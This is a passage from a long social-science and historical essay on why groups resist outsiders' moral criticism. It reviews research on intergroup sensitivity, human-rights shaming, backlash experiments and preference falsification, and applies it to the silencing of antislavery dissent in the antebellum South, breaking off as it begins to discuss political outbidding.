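In the early 2000s, the Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues had Australians read short scripts in which a speaker criticized Australia. The researchers told some readers that the speaker was Australian and others that he was foreign. Readers tolerated the criticism surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but were more defensive when it came from a foreigner. Hornsey called this difference the intergroup sensitivity effect.

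In 2004, Hornsey and Armin Imani tested whether people reject foreigners' criticism of Australia because they think foreigners don't know the country. They told some readers that the foreign critic had lived and worked there for several years, but these critics faced "just as much defensiveness" as foreigners who had never visited (University of Queensland, 2004). Readers' guesses about motive did help explain why foreigners met more defensiveness than Australians. Readers thought a fellow Australian meant the criticism constructively, and were less sure that a foreigner did. But the defensiveness could have come first, since someone who dislikes a remark may go looking for a bad motive behind it.

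Hornsey found the same pattern among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, and *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports it among Black, white and Latino students. If planters reacted the same way, they would have been no more receptive to a Northerner who had spent ten years in Charleston than to one who had never left Boston. Unlike the Australians, who had only their pride to lose by agreeing with criticism, planters stood to lose their labor force.

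People's reactions depend on what they are criticized for as well as who criticizes them. *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2021) reports studies in which people recalled being criticized at work. In the first study, 196 people each recalled one critic from their own group and one from another. About half recalled criticism of their competence, and the rest recalled criticism of their morals. Those who recalled criticism of their competence thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve and more often said they had changed, whichever group the critic came from. The two sets of memories were of different incidents, and a badly written report is easier to fix than a reputation for lying. Still, the result suggests that moral critics start at a disadvantage even within their own group. Brodnax's complaint in 1832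 that slavery was ruining Virginia's economy was closer to criticism of competence, which people accept more readily.

Rösler and her colleagues also point out that individual members can do little about criticism of their whole group. A clerk who is told he was rude can apologize, but a farmer with two slaves who is told that the South is wicked can't reform the South, so he takes the charge only as an insult.

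But *Who says we are bad people?* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to an outsider's criticism when doing nothing might make others see them as bad people. In its experiments, concern for the group's image explained this response. The same concern can therefore lead a group either to defend itself proudly or to do what its critics ask.

### How shaming comes to look like contempt

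Human rights organizations often rely on shaming, or publicly condemning a government or group to make it change its conduct. The political scientist Jack Snyder thinks this often makes things worse. In *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019), he defines shaming narrowly, as emotionally charged public criticism that denounces or humiliates people in a way that targets their identity. He contrasts it with criticism that makes people feel guilty about a bad act, which they can stop and make up for. Shame concerns a person's character, and it isn't clear what anyone could do to repair that.

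Snyder's argument begins with social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the standing of the groups they belong to. An outsider who calls a common custom shameful therefore seems to despise everyone who follows it. People who feel despised may begin to fear for their group's independence and safety. Clergy and other local leaders already have followers, meeting places and a stock of traditional arguments, so they can recruit frightened people to resist. They present the custom as part of who the group is, and the critics as bullies. If the resistance grows into a mass movement with its own ideology and institutions, it can outlast the criticism that started it.

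Snyder's best example comes from Kenya. In the 1920s and 1930s, British churches tried to shame their parishioners into giving up female genital cutting, and the independence leader Jomo Kenyatta used the campaign as a prime example of British cultural imperialism. By the end of the century, the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 percent in the Kabare region, where the clergy had discussed the practice with people, but was still around 60 percent in the Kigare region, where they had used shaming and excommunication. The regions may also have differed in many other ways over those seventy years, and Snyder reports that the strongest predictors of giving up the practice were a mother's income outside the home and access to world media.

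Critics can also shame people they never meant to accuse. Snyder looked at the ten most recent reports by Human Rights Watch, which tries to criticize governments and individual offenders rather than whole peoples. He judged that six to eight of the reports went as far as shaming the government. In all ten cases the abuse reflected attitudes common in the population, so ordinary citizens had some reason to feel accused too.

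Outsiders may also hurt the wrong people. Members who identify weakly with their group are the most willing to accept an outsider's criticism, but they seldom hold power. Snyder cites research by Galia Press-Barnathan, who argues that boycotts of Israel hurt cosmopolitan Israelis but hardly bother committed nationalists.

The campaign against foot-binding in China went much better. Chinese nationalists told their compatriots that the custom made China look backward to the rest of the world. Foreign opinion gave the argument its force, but the people making it were Chinese and wanted China to be respected. Snyder concludes that shaming works best when it comes from an insider or a widely respected outsider, targets particular acts and lets the offender regain good standing.

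His article supports a theory with selected cases, and he concedes that a calculated response can look like one driven by hurt feelings. When China answered foreign criticism in the 1990s with indignant official papers and vague promises, its leaders may have been angry or may have been managing public relations.

### Rivals and allies

Rochelle Terman, also a political scientist, explains defiance by the relationship between the critic and the target. In an essay for Public Seminar, she argues that governments often denounce their rivals because doing so carries little risk, pleases voters at home and damages an opponent. The accused government can see this, so it finds the charge less credible, and it has no friendship to protect by giving way. Governments criticize allies less often because the risk is greater. When an ally does object, the target has more reason to believe the objection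 is sincere and more to lose by ignoring it. Shaming is therefore more likely to work between allies, even though it is more common between rivals.

Terman (2016), in *Backlash*, tested part of this with records of the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments comment on one another's human rights practices. She found that whether a government accepted or defied a criticism depended on its relationship with the critic, whichever right was at issue. But accepting a criticism in the review doesn't oblige a government to change anything. Terman also thinks that rivals criticize more harshly than friends do, which makes it harder to separate the effects of relationship and tone.

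Her main example of defiance is Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill of 2009, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned the bill and suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see it as a symbol of national sovereignty, politicians found they could gain by championing it, and parliament passed it unanimously. President Museveni, who by all accounts had wanted something milder, signed it in February 2014. Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the law that August because parliament had passed it without a quorum. The case shows how foreign pressure can strengthen a harsh policy, but it doesn't show that moral criticism alone did so, because donors also withheld money.

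### Experiments that found a backlash

In historical cases like these, critics choose their targets, and they may condemn a government because they see more repression coming. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who hears the criticism. Researchers can then look for a backlash, which is a measurable shift away from what the critics asked for, caused by the criticism.

Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2024), in *Whose critique matters?*, surveyed Jewish Israelis in the fall of 2021. Of the publics in these experiments, Jewish Israelis come closest to being a dominant group, because they are most of the voters in a state that holds power over Palestinians in the West Bank who can't vote in its elections. According to UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024), more than 2,000 people took part. They read a statement that Israel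 bears responsibility for the Palestinians' dismal condition and must act to change it. The speaker was an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American, and addressed either Israelis or an international audience.

Respondents agreed more with the statement when an Israeli made it, and they thought better of the speaker. They became less supportive of improving Israel's human rights practices when the speaker was American, Jewish or not, but not when the speaker was Israeli. Jewish Americans' only advantage over other Americans was that respondents thought they had better intentions. Respondents saw an Israeli who spoke abroad as less constructive than one who spoke at home, but the audience made no other difference.

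The statement was mild by the standards of politics and carried no threat or boycott, so the result is fairly direct evidence that moral criticism from outsiders can produce a backlash. It is weaker evidence that insiders persuade, because the Israeli critic avoided a backlash but wasn't shown to change anyone's mind.

Another Israeli experiment used a country ranking instead of a speaker. In *Do international rankings affect public opinion?*, Cavari, Efrat and Yair (2024) told 4,016 people that Israel ranked either 14th or 78th of 180 countries in either human rights or the environment. The high ranking improved people's opinion of Israel's record, but the low one did not worsen it. People who read that Israel was 78th in human rights rated its record 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than respondents had rated it before reading anything. The low ranking made almost no difference on the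 environment, which divides Israelis much less.

Cavari and colleagues suggest that the rise of 0.06 could be a backlash. But the study had no control group, since every respondent saw one of the two rankings, and the before and after questions were worded differently. Even the "low" ranking put Israel in the upper half of the list, so a citizen who expected worse could reasonably have raised his opinion.

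In 2022, Brian Greenhill and Dan Reiter ran an experiment on criticism connected with the UN Convention Against Torture. Cavari and colleagues count it among the experiments that found a backlash, and also cite it for the point that verbal shaming may not move citizens to political action.

Such results may have causes other than wounded pride. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Although their own countries were not the ones accused, respondents became less likely to believe the accusation and less willing to have their governments sanction Russia when the accusation came from the United States. The same accusation from the International Criminal Court had small effects, mostly in the intended direction.

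Chaudoin and Lim attribute this to how much listeners trust the accuser. To see how much distrust their explanation requires, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country is guilty.

| How the listener thinks the accuser behaves | Chance of guilt after an accusation |
| --- | --- |
| Accuses 80% of guilty countries and 20% of innocent ones | 80% |
| Accuses 80% of both | 50% |
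| Accuses 40% of guilty countries and 80% of innocent ones | 33% |

An accusation gives a listener no reason to change his mind if he thinks the accuser would make it whether or not it was true. It gives him reason to believe more strongly that the accused is innocent only if he thinks the accuser is more likely to accuse the innocent than the guilty. Some people may think this about the United States. Others may have found the accusation irritating.

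The American accusation also lowered respondents' trust in the United States, while the court's accusation raised trust in the court. A critic people already distrust may therefore become less persuasive with each accusation, even if every accusation is true.

### Experiments that found persuasion

In other experiments, the public sided with the foreign critics. For the main experiment in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Respondents then read what the government did next, and half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

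| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism lowered approval of the government by 22 points when the government had made only a small effort, a 5 percent cut. Criticism made hardly any difference when the government had kept its word, or when it had done nothing, which few Americans approved of anyway. Tingley and Tomz think shaming works best on people who have reasons both to approve and to disapprove. A 5 percent cut partly kept the promise and partly broke it, and the critics drew attention to the broken part. Approval of the small cut fell less among Republicans than among Democrats, but still fell by 15 points.

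If the government admitted that the critics were right and promised to do more, its approval fell by 8 points instead of 22. If it told other countries to stop meddling, its approval fell by 16 points. A government that wanted to keep its policy would thus have kept more approval in this experiment by admitting fault and promising to do more than by rejecting the criticism, at least until people noticed that the policy hadn't changed.

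In January 2021 Tingley and Tomz asked 2,878 people about the 5 percent cut and varied who did the shaming. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, other countries or both. Cavari and colleagues expected Israelis to take a ranking more seriously from the US government, which they trust, than from an international body or an activist group, but found no difference. Both results count against applying Terman's distinction between allies and rivals to ordinary citizens. It may still apply to governments, which have alliances to maintain.

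Koliev, Page and Tallberg (2022), in *The Domestic Impact of International Shaming*, found that in Sweden, too, international criticism substantially reduced support for the government's policies on climate and human rights, both among people who supported the governing parties and among those who didn't. Criticism over human rights had the stronger effect. The government's replies didn't weaken that effect, although they seemed to weaken the effect of criticism over climate. So the subject of human rights doesn't by itself produce a backlash.

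The publics in these countries started with different beliefs. Only 17 percent of Americans approved of breaking the climate pledge entirely, even without foreign criticism. In Sweden, criticism worked best on people who already cared about climate action, human rights and international cooperation. In Israel, according to a survey that Cavari and colleagues cite, 80 percent of people on the right thought human rights organizations were harming the country. Outsiders seem to persuade people when they appeal to a standard those people already accept.

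This is discouraging for critics of a dominant group, because the group has reasons to reject their standard. The Americans were judging a hypothetical policy that would raise energy prices by 4 or 10 percent, while a slaveholder who accepted the abolitionists' standard would have had to give up most of his wealth. Slaveholders shared some of their critics' beliefs, including those in the Declaration of Independence and the Bible, but the South still did not respond as Sweden did.

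### People who choose to hear the criticism

All of these researchers made people read criticism that they might otherwise never have looked at. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) first tested whether people wanted to read it. In June 2021 he showed 1,163 Chinese internet users three headlines and asked which article they would like to read. The headlines were about the United States condemning China's response to COVID-19, foreign students in Guangzhou getting vaccinated, and monster movies losing their appeal. About a third (397) chose the American criticism.

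Gruffydd-Jones then ignored their choices and assigned each person at random to read either the criticism or the article on monster movies. In the critical article, the US secretary of state accused China of concealing the epidemic and doing nothing to stop it. Afterward, respondents rated how well the authorities had handled the outbreak and how satisfied they were with their government and country, and said whether they would support independent inquiries into the early response.

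Nationalists were less likely than other people to choose the critical article. Among those who chose it, 62 percent had above-average nationalism, compared with 74 percent of those who didn't. The researcher had predicted that nationalists would seek out the criticism, perhaps because they enjoy being angry at it.

The people who had chosen to read the criticism hardly reacted, and almost all the changes in their answers were smaller than one percentage point. Those who had chosen something else rallied around their government after reading the criticism. Their satisfaction rose by 3 points with the central government and by 4.8 with local government. They also became 3.2 points more likely to call China the best country in the world and 5.2 points more likely to call it a democracy. But neither group's opinion of how China had handled COVID-19 changed much. Gruffydd-Jones thinks people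 had already settled that question from their own experience during the previous year.

They also became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into the early response, which is close to what the critics wanted. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that these readers expected an inquiry to clear their country's name. That is plausible, since they also became more supportive of an inquiry into the American response. Even so, their attitudes only partly hardened, because they praised their government more but also wanted it investigated.

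The contrast between willing and unwilling readers is less certain than it looks. If both groups really responded alike, a difference this large in support for the government would still appear by chance about 3 times in 100. The willing readers were the smaller group, so a modest effect among them would have been easier to miss. Most of them were fairly nationalist, so a 12-point gap in nationalism can't easily explain why only one group rallied. Even in an anonymous survey, some respondents may have praised the government out of caution after reading a foreign attack on it.

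If the finding holds up, experiments that make every participant read criticism will exaggerate the backlash, because most foreign criticism reaches only people who look for it. The finding also explains why governments publicize attacks on themselves. The *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese state tabloid, has printed more than a hundred stories about American criticism of China's human rights record. Since nationalists don't seem to want such stories, Gruffydd-Jones argues that the paper runs them because they are useful to the regime.

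Calhoun did something similar when he had antislavery petitions read aloud in the Senate. The abolitionists had already helped him by mailing pamphlets to Southerners who hadn't asked for them. Gruffydd-Jones advises campaigners who fear a backlash to keep their criticism out of newspapers loyal to the other side and let interested people find it. Abolitionists could hardly have followed this advice, because they also needed to rouse the North, and Calhoun could get anything they printed in Boston.

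### The backfire effect

The common idea that arguing with people only makes them more stubborn owes much to an experiment that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. They gave students a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some students also read a correction, which cited an official report that Iraq had no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed, which Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect. When they repeated the test a few months later, the effect for Iraq mostly disappeared, though a similar one appeared for a claim about tax cuts.

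Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected politicians' claims on 52 issues, many chosen because they divided Americans by party. None of the corrections reliably backfired. People's beliefs generally became more accurate, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested opinions as well as facts. In three large experiments, they gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, some of which contradicted their existing views. They found no backlash. People on both sides of a question tended to move a little toward the evidence and stay about as far apart as before.

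These studies make it unlikely that people harden whenever someone contradicts them. They don't show that the Israeli and Chinese results are wrong, because the messages were different. Wood and Porter corrected a claim, and Guess and Coppock supplied research findings. None of these studies had a foreigner tell readers that their country was behaving badly. The same person could accept a statistic and still resent moral criticism from a foreigner.

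People can also change their minds about a fact without changing sides. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to test corrections of false claims that Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign. The corrections made Trump's supporters believe the claims less, but they still liked him just as much. Gruffydd-Jones's reluctant readers became more loyal to the government without changing their opinion of the COVID-19 response. A planter could have believed an abolitionist pamphlet's account of a whipping and still felt prouder of the South after reading it.

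Even so, the failed replications are a reason to be careful with the experiments that found a backlash. Corrections were also widely thought to backfire until researchers ran larger tests. Abramson and colleagues registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out a surprising result afterward, but nobody has yet tested shaming on 52 issues, as researchers did with corrections.

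### From survey answers to ruling groups

The people in these surveys answered within minutes of reading a paragraph, and nobody surveyed them again a month later. The increase in loyalty may fade within a day, or it may grow, as in Rabin's model, if people then talk to neighbors who have read the same thing.

Most respondents had also heard similar criticism before. In a pilot survey, Gruffydd-Jones found that 174 of 210 people already knew of foreign complaints about China's COVID-19 policies, and Israelis have heard criticism over the Palestinians for decades. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more complaint. If years of criticism had already hardened or softened a public, the group that read nothing would have changed as much as the group that read the criticism, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change.

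Rulers may react quite differently from their publics. Snyder notes that politicians are used to abuse and that wealthy people can pay others to protect their image. He thinks critics do better by shaming the relatives, colleagues or customers whose good opinion these people want to keep. A ruler also has more at stake than pride, and can use a foreign attack without being hurt by it, as Calhoun did.

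Statistical studies of governments measure what rulers do, but the results are hard to interpret because critics choose their targets. Snyder cites Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2008 finding that governments sometimes respond to shaming by reducing the abuse that critics have named and increasing another kind. A survey of the public would miss that response, and so would a critic who kept counting only the first abuse.

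## How dissenters inside the ruling group are silenced or driven out

When dissent is dangerous, a ruling group's public doctrine can harden even if no member changes his mind, because the doubters fall silent or leave. A white Southerner who criticized slavery in the 1850s could lose his job or his safety, whereas people who answer an anonymous survey risk very little by being honest.

### Preference falsification

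The economist Timur Kuran named this behavior "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition, "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A person's private preference is what he would express if nobody put pressure on him, and his public preference is what he conveys to others. Someone who keeps quiet is not lying, but his neighbors will usually assume he agrees.

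In Kuran's theory, people differ in how many other dissenters they need to see before they will speak. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls the list of these numbers, from boldest to most timid, a threshold sequence. Losing a few bold people can have a large effect on how many others speak.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 approve of a practice and 40 think it wrong. Ten of the 40 will say so whatever anyone else does. Another ten will speak only if they hear at least 10 others, the next ten only if they hear 20, and the last ten only if they hear 30. The first ten speak, the second ten join them, and so on until all 40 are speaking.

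Then the ten boldest move away. The most timid doubters now hear only 29 others, one fewer than they need, so they stop speaking. That leaves 20 speakers, each of whom hears 19 others, so the ten who need 20 stop too. The remaining ten hear only nine others, so they stop as well.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 100 | 90 |
| Think the practice wrong | 40 (40%) | 30 (33%) |
| Say so in public | 40 (40%) | 0 |

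A third of the group still opposes the practice, but a visitor would hear no opposition. A penalty can also silence critics without anyone leaving. If a fine silences the ten boldest, the other 30 stop for the same reasons, and nobody criticizes a practice that 40 of the 100 members think is wrong. The process can also reverse. If the ten who left returned, all 40 would soon be speaking again. Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

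In 1830, some Kentuckians planned an abolition society that would not organize until it had fifty members, according to Adams (1908), in *The Neglected Period of Anti-Slavery in America (1808-1831)*. Fourteen men signed the first call, and 34 more, including some with national reputations, joined within a few weeks, bringing the total to 48. The society never formed, which Adams blames on the lack of a strong leader.

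### The Southern antislavery societies

Benjamin Lundy, a Quaker who edited the antislavery paper *Genius of Universal Emancipation*, counted about 130 antislavery societies in the United States in 1827. Most of them were in slave states.

| | Societies | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Carolina | 50 | 3,000 |
| Tennessee | 25 | 1,000 |
| Maryland | 11 | 500 |
| Virginia | 8 | 250 |
| Kentucky | 8 | 200 |
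| Delaware and the District of Columbia | 4 | 200 |
| All slave states and the District | 106 | 5,150 |
| Free states | 24 | about 1,500 |

Adams reads the count differently, as the total of Lundy's list for all the states, to which he added ten or twelve societies in Illinois and forty or fifty that had not reported. But the entries for the slave states and the District add up to 106, which supports the usual reading.

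The membership figures are rougher. Twenty-three branches of the North Carolina society reported about 1,000 members in total in 1826. Adams found the claim of nearly 3,000 in an address by the Maryland society, which had a reason to make the movement look large.

These societies were also milder than the Northern ones that came later. Many of their members wanted gradual emancipation, often with removal to Africa. The society in Alexandria, Virginia, had nineteen members in 1827. According to *Abolition Societies*, local opinion kept them from campaigning for laws against slavery, so they helped Black people who were illegally held as slaves.

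By 1837 there were 1,300 antislavery societies, all of them in the North, according to Macmillan's *Organizing against Slavery*. The *Liberator* reported an incomplete list of 1,006 that August. The Southern movement had disappeared in ten years.

That changed what Southerners could hear much more than what they believed. Even if Lundy's figures were right, only about one white person in 700 in the slave states belonged to an antislavery society. He listed none in South Carolina, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi or Louisiana, so the main cotton states already had hardly any organized dissent.

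### The mail campaign of 1835

The American Anti-Slavery Society, based in New York, tried to reach Southerners by mail. Lewis Tappan, a silk merchant who ran its publications, used cheap steam presses and had volunteers look up the addresses of politicians, ministers and businessmen. According to an excerpt from J. D. Dickey's *The Republic of Violence* in *Time*, the society mailed 175,000 items from New York in five weeks in the late summer of 1835, and more than a million in all. Many pictured whippings and chains, and one of the four periodicals it sent was for children.

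The steamship *Columbia* brought a load of them to Charleston on July 29. The historian Susan Wyly-Jones, whose article the Zinn Education Project's *July 29, 1835* excerpts, describes what followed. Alfred Huger, the postmaster, refused to give the papers to a committee of wealthy citizens but agreed to hold them until he had instructions from Washington. He put them in a separate sack. That night a group called the Lynch Men pried open a post office window, took that sack and left the ordinary mail alone. They burned the papers the next evening, along with effigies of three abolitionists, before a crowd of nearly 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. (Other accounts put the crowd at 3,000.)

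Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, declined to rebuke Huger for holding back the papers. He wrote that postal officers had a higher obligation to their communities than to the laws, and that if someone perverted the laws to destroy the community, "it is patriotism to disregard them". The postmaster of New York had already promised to send no more abolitionist papers until he heard from Washington, so Kendall's response did more than the bonfire to keep the pamphlets from Southern readers.

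White Southerners held more than 150 meetings against abolition between August and December, in every slave state except Kentucky and Delaware. Local elites led the meetings, and whites of all classes attended. Wyly-Jones sees them as displays of white unity but also finds in them a fear of disunity, including worries about poor whites and complacent planters. Vigilance committees searched stagecoaches and post offices for pamphlets. People whose neighbors suspected them of sympathizing with abolition faced trial, expulsion, beatings and in some cases murder.

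Some readers did change their minds. William Brisbane, a minister from Beaufort, South Carolina, had inherited many slaves. He tried to answer the abolitionists' arguments but couldn't fully do so, according to *Ablaze* (2022). He freed most of his slaves and moved to Ohio, where many of them joined him. One planter's case doesn't show how many others the pamphlets might have persuaded, but the Lynch Men had some reason to think that burning the pamphlets mattered.

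Brisbane later wrote pamphlets for white South Carolinians who owned no slaves. He hardly mentioned abolition and argued that rich planters had taken more than their share of political power. In 1849 a mob in Pendleton seized 38 such pamphlets from the post office and burned them on the village green. John Barrett, a young man from Indiana who had been collecting addresses for the mailings, spent that summer in the Spartanburg jail and died while out on bail. The historian Stephen West concludes that a slaveholding minority was policing the opinions of the majority who owned no slaves.

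### Laws, petitions and churches

Southern legislatures had begun to punish antislavery writing before the *Liberator* existed. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an appeal that urged slaves to resist. Georgia responded that year by making it a capital crime to circulate writings that might incite slaves to revolt, and North Carolina passed a similar law in 1830, with death for a second offense. Virginia's code of 1849 went further by punishing moral arguments against slavery even when the audience was white. Anyone who said or wrote that owners had no right of property in their slaves could get a year in jail and a $500 fine.

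John C. Calhoun proposed a federal bill to stop postmasters from delivering antislavery papers in states that banned them. The Senate narrowly defeated it, but Southern postmasters kept withholding the papers.

*To be 'Read by the Whole People'* (Brooke, 2002) describes how the House of Representatives used the gag rule from 1836 to 1844 to lay aside antislavery petitions without discussion. Former president John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman from Massachusetts, fought the rule and faced a threat of censure for it in 1837. He hoped newspapers would carry the debate over the rule to the whole country. The rule mostly silenced Northerners, because they had sent most of the petitions. It may still have helped Southern unity by preventing debates in which a Southern congressman might have broken ranks, as many Virginia legislators had in 1832.

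The church splits probably did more to isolate Southern doubters. Baptists, Methodists and Presbyterians made up more than 90 percent of Southern churchgoers, according to *Proslavery Writing*. The Presbyterians split in 1837, 1857 and 1861, the Methodists in 1844 and the Baptists in 1845. *Proslavery Writing* says Southerners demanded that their churches clear slaveholders of sin and expel abolitionists as heretics. The first Presbyterian split was also about theology, but slavery plainly caused the Methodist and Baptist splits. Northern Methodists objected to a Georgia bishop who owned slaves, and the Baptists' mission board would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries.

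Before these splits, a Southern minister who disliked slavery had allies at his church's national meetings. Afterward, only Southerners ran his denomination, its newspapers and its schools. A national church evenly divided over slavery could become two churches that each seemed nearly unanimous, without any member changing his mind.

### The people who left

The largest departures came before the pamphlets. *Southern Quakers and Slavery* (Weeks, 1896) traced them through the certificates that Quaker meetings gave to members who moved. In 1800 a whole meeting on the Trent River in North Carolina left for Ohio. One of its leaders, Borden Stanton, explained that they had wanted to live where nobody held slaves. He also saw no prospect of making converts in North Carolina because of the oppression there. At Bush River in South Carolina, a visiting preacher warned Quakers that they would be killed,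 as whites had been in the Haitian Revolution, unless they got away from slavery. Members sold land worth ten to twenty dollars an acre for three to six dollars, and the meeting had collapsed by about 1808.

The Quaker meeting at New Garden, in central North Carolina, issued 245 certificates for members moving to Ohio and Indiana between 1801 and 1866. About two-thirds date from before 1827, so most of these Quakers weren't fleeing the crackdown of the 1830s. Good land in the West also attracted them, and Stanton mentioned that his group had found plenty of it. Whatever their reasons, they took their votes and example with them, and Quakers had founded many of the societies on Lundy's list.

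Later critics had less choice about leaving. James Birney, a Kentuckian who had owned slaves in Alabama, freed the people he still held in 1834 and tried to start an antislavery newspaper in Danville, Kentucky. Neighbors threatened him and he could not get the paper printed there, so he moved across the Ohio River to Cincinnati. He later ran for president twice for the antislavery Liberty Party.

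Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a slaveholding judge in Charleston, moved to Philadelphia in the 1820s and became Quakers. In 1836 Angelina published *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South*, writing as a Southerner to other Southerners. Officials in Charleston burned copies and told her family that the police would arrest her if she came home.

These critics also lost their standing as insiders when they left. Birney and the Grimkés knew slavery firsthand, but once they were writing from Ohio and Pennsylvania, a planter could dismiss them as Northern agitators.

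### Benjamin Hedrick's dismissal

Benjamin Hedrick, a North Carolinian, taught chemistry at the state university in Chapel Hill. He opposed the spread of slavery but had not tried to publicize his views. According to NCpedia, someone at the polls in August 1856 asked him whether he would vote for John C. Frémont, the presidential candidate of the new Republican Party, which wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. Hedrick said he would if the party had a ticket in North Carolina.

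The next month the *North Carolina Standard*, a leading Democratic newspaper, called for schools to drive out anyone with "black Republican opinions". Hedrick answered in the same paper on October 4, against the advice of friends, and compared his beliefs with those of Washington and Jefferson. He had a good case, since Jefferson had said harsher things about slavery than Hedrick had, and Virginia's legislators had called it an evil in 1832 without losing their positions for it.

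Two days later the faculty voted 12 to 1 to denounce his political views. Henri Herrisse, the French instructor, cast the only no vote, but he did not defend him. In the minutes that ANCHOR reproduces, Herrisse explained that nobody was accusing the faculty of Black Republicanism or was likely to suspect them of it. The vote shows why historians find private opinion so hard to recover. The minutes would look the same whether all twelve were sincere or several were protecting their jobs.

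On October 11 a committee of the trustees approved the faculty's action. In its minutes, published in Documenting the American South's *Executive Committee of the Board of Trustees Minutes, October 11, 1856* (2005), the committee faulted Hedrick for breaking a custom that forbade professors to become political agitators. It concluded that he had largely destroyed his usefulness to the university, but did not say that he was wrong about slavery. Yet before the *Standard* demanded that schools get rid of people like him, Hedrick had only answered a question.

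Ten days later a crowd in Salisbury tried to tar and feather Hedrick, and he soon left for the North. One newspaper wrote, in an article that House Divided reprints, that it had kept silent to avoid helping make him a martyr. Its editors evidently understood that punishing a dissenter in public also draws attention to him.

### The Cottesloe consultation

In South Africa, churchmen put their criticism of apartheid on record shortly before the pressure on them began. After police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville in March 1960, the World Council of Churches arranged a meeting with its South African member churches, held that December at Cottesloe, in Johannesburg. The delegates included white ministers of the Dutch Reformed Church, to which most Afrikaners belonged and which had long supported apartheid on religious grounds.

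The meeting's statement said that the Bible gave no grounds for forbidding interracial marriage, and that no church should exclude a believer because of color. It also supported people's right to own land where they lived and to take part in government. The Dutch Reformed delegates from the Cape and the Transvaal backed the statement, though they said they still accepted some form of racial separation. A smaller Afrikaner church rejected the statement.

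Prime Minister Hendrik Verwoerd replied that the delegates had spoken only for themselves and that their churches had yet to speak. In 1961 the Cape and Transvaal synods repudiated the statement and left the World Council. Under pressure from the government and their own churches, delegates backed away from what they had endorsed, but Beyers Naudé refused to do so. He lost his position as a minister in 1963, when he became head of the Christian Institute, an interracial group opposed to apartheid. In 1977 the government banned him, which restricted his movements and made it illegal to quote him.

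The delegates who gave way are a better example of preference falsification than almost anyone in the Southern record, because they probably didn't come to a new view of the Bible in a few months. The synods are a weaker example, because most of their members had never endorsed the statement and many may have sincerely disagreed with it.

### How much of the Southern change silence explains

Silencing explains why published criticism of slavery disappeared from the South after 1835, but it explains the growth of the proslavery defense less well. Fear can make people keep quiet or repeat a slogan, but it doesn't usually make them write long books. Stringfellow and Fitzhugh wrote far more than their neighbors required. The threat of punishment did protect such writers from local critics who might have pointed out their mistakes.

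The effect also differed by region. North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia had an organized antislavery minority to silence. In the cotton states, where the positive-good defense was strongest, few whites had ever opposed slavery in public, so the crackdown can't account for much of the change there.

Some evidence of private doubt survives. Weeks reports that in 1836 Virginia's Quakers complained that the abolition societies had "closed the door of usefulness" to people who wanted to help slaves, but also said that the desire to free slaves was spreading in the state. The Quakers may have heard confidences that other people didn't, or they may have been hopeful. Faust found few pangs of conscience in planters' letters. Election returns are of little use for measuring private doubt, because a man like Hedrick had no Republican ticket to vote for in 1856, and Virginians had to announce their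 votes aloud.

About 70 percent of white families in North Carolina held no slaves, according to ANCHOR. Slaveholders searched these families' mail, which suggests they were unsure of the families' support. But they may have feared opposition that didn't exist.

By Kuran's theory, if a large share of white Southerners had secretly opposed slavery, many should have said so once slaveholders could no longer punish them. Some did after 1865, but there was no general shift in opinion, and Southern legislatures quickly passed laws to limit the freedom of former slaves. This counts against a hidden majority opposed to slavery, though the test is imperfect because defeat brought new pressures on what people said, including loyalty to the dead and, for some, the advantages of telling Northern officials what they wanted to hear.

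By then, thirty years of enforced agreement had probably also changed private opinion. A white Southerner born in 1835 could reach 25 without hearing a minister, teacher or editor in his own town call slavery wrong.

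## How political competition rewards the firmest defenders

After a ruling group has silenced its dissenters, its politicians still compete for votes. They can't win any by attacking a practice that everyone claims to support, but they can accuse one another of defending it too weakly. Political scientists use the term outbidding for this competition to appear the group's firmest defender. It came to dominate white Southern politics after May 1954, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race.

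### How a moderate majority can lose

Suppose a town has 100 voters and a practice that few of them think about. Sixty would accept a small change to it, but they care more about roads and pensions. The other 40 would accept no change. As long as nobody attacks the practice, all 100 vote on roads and pensions.

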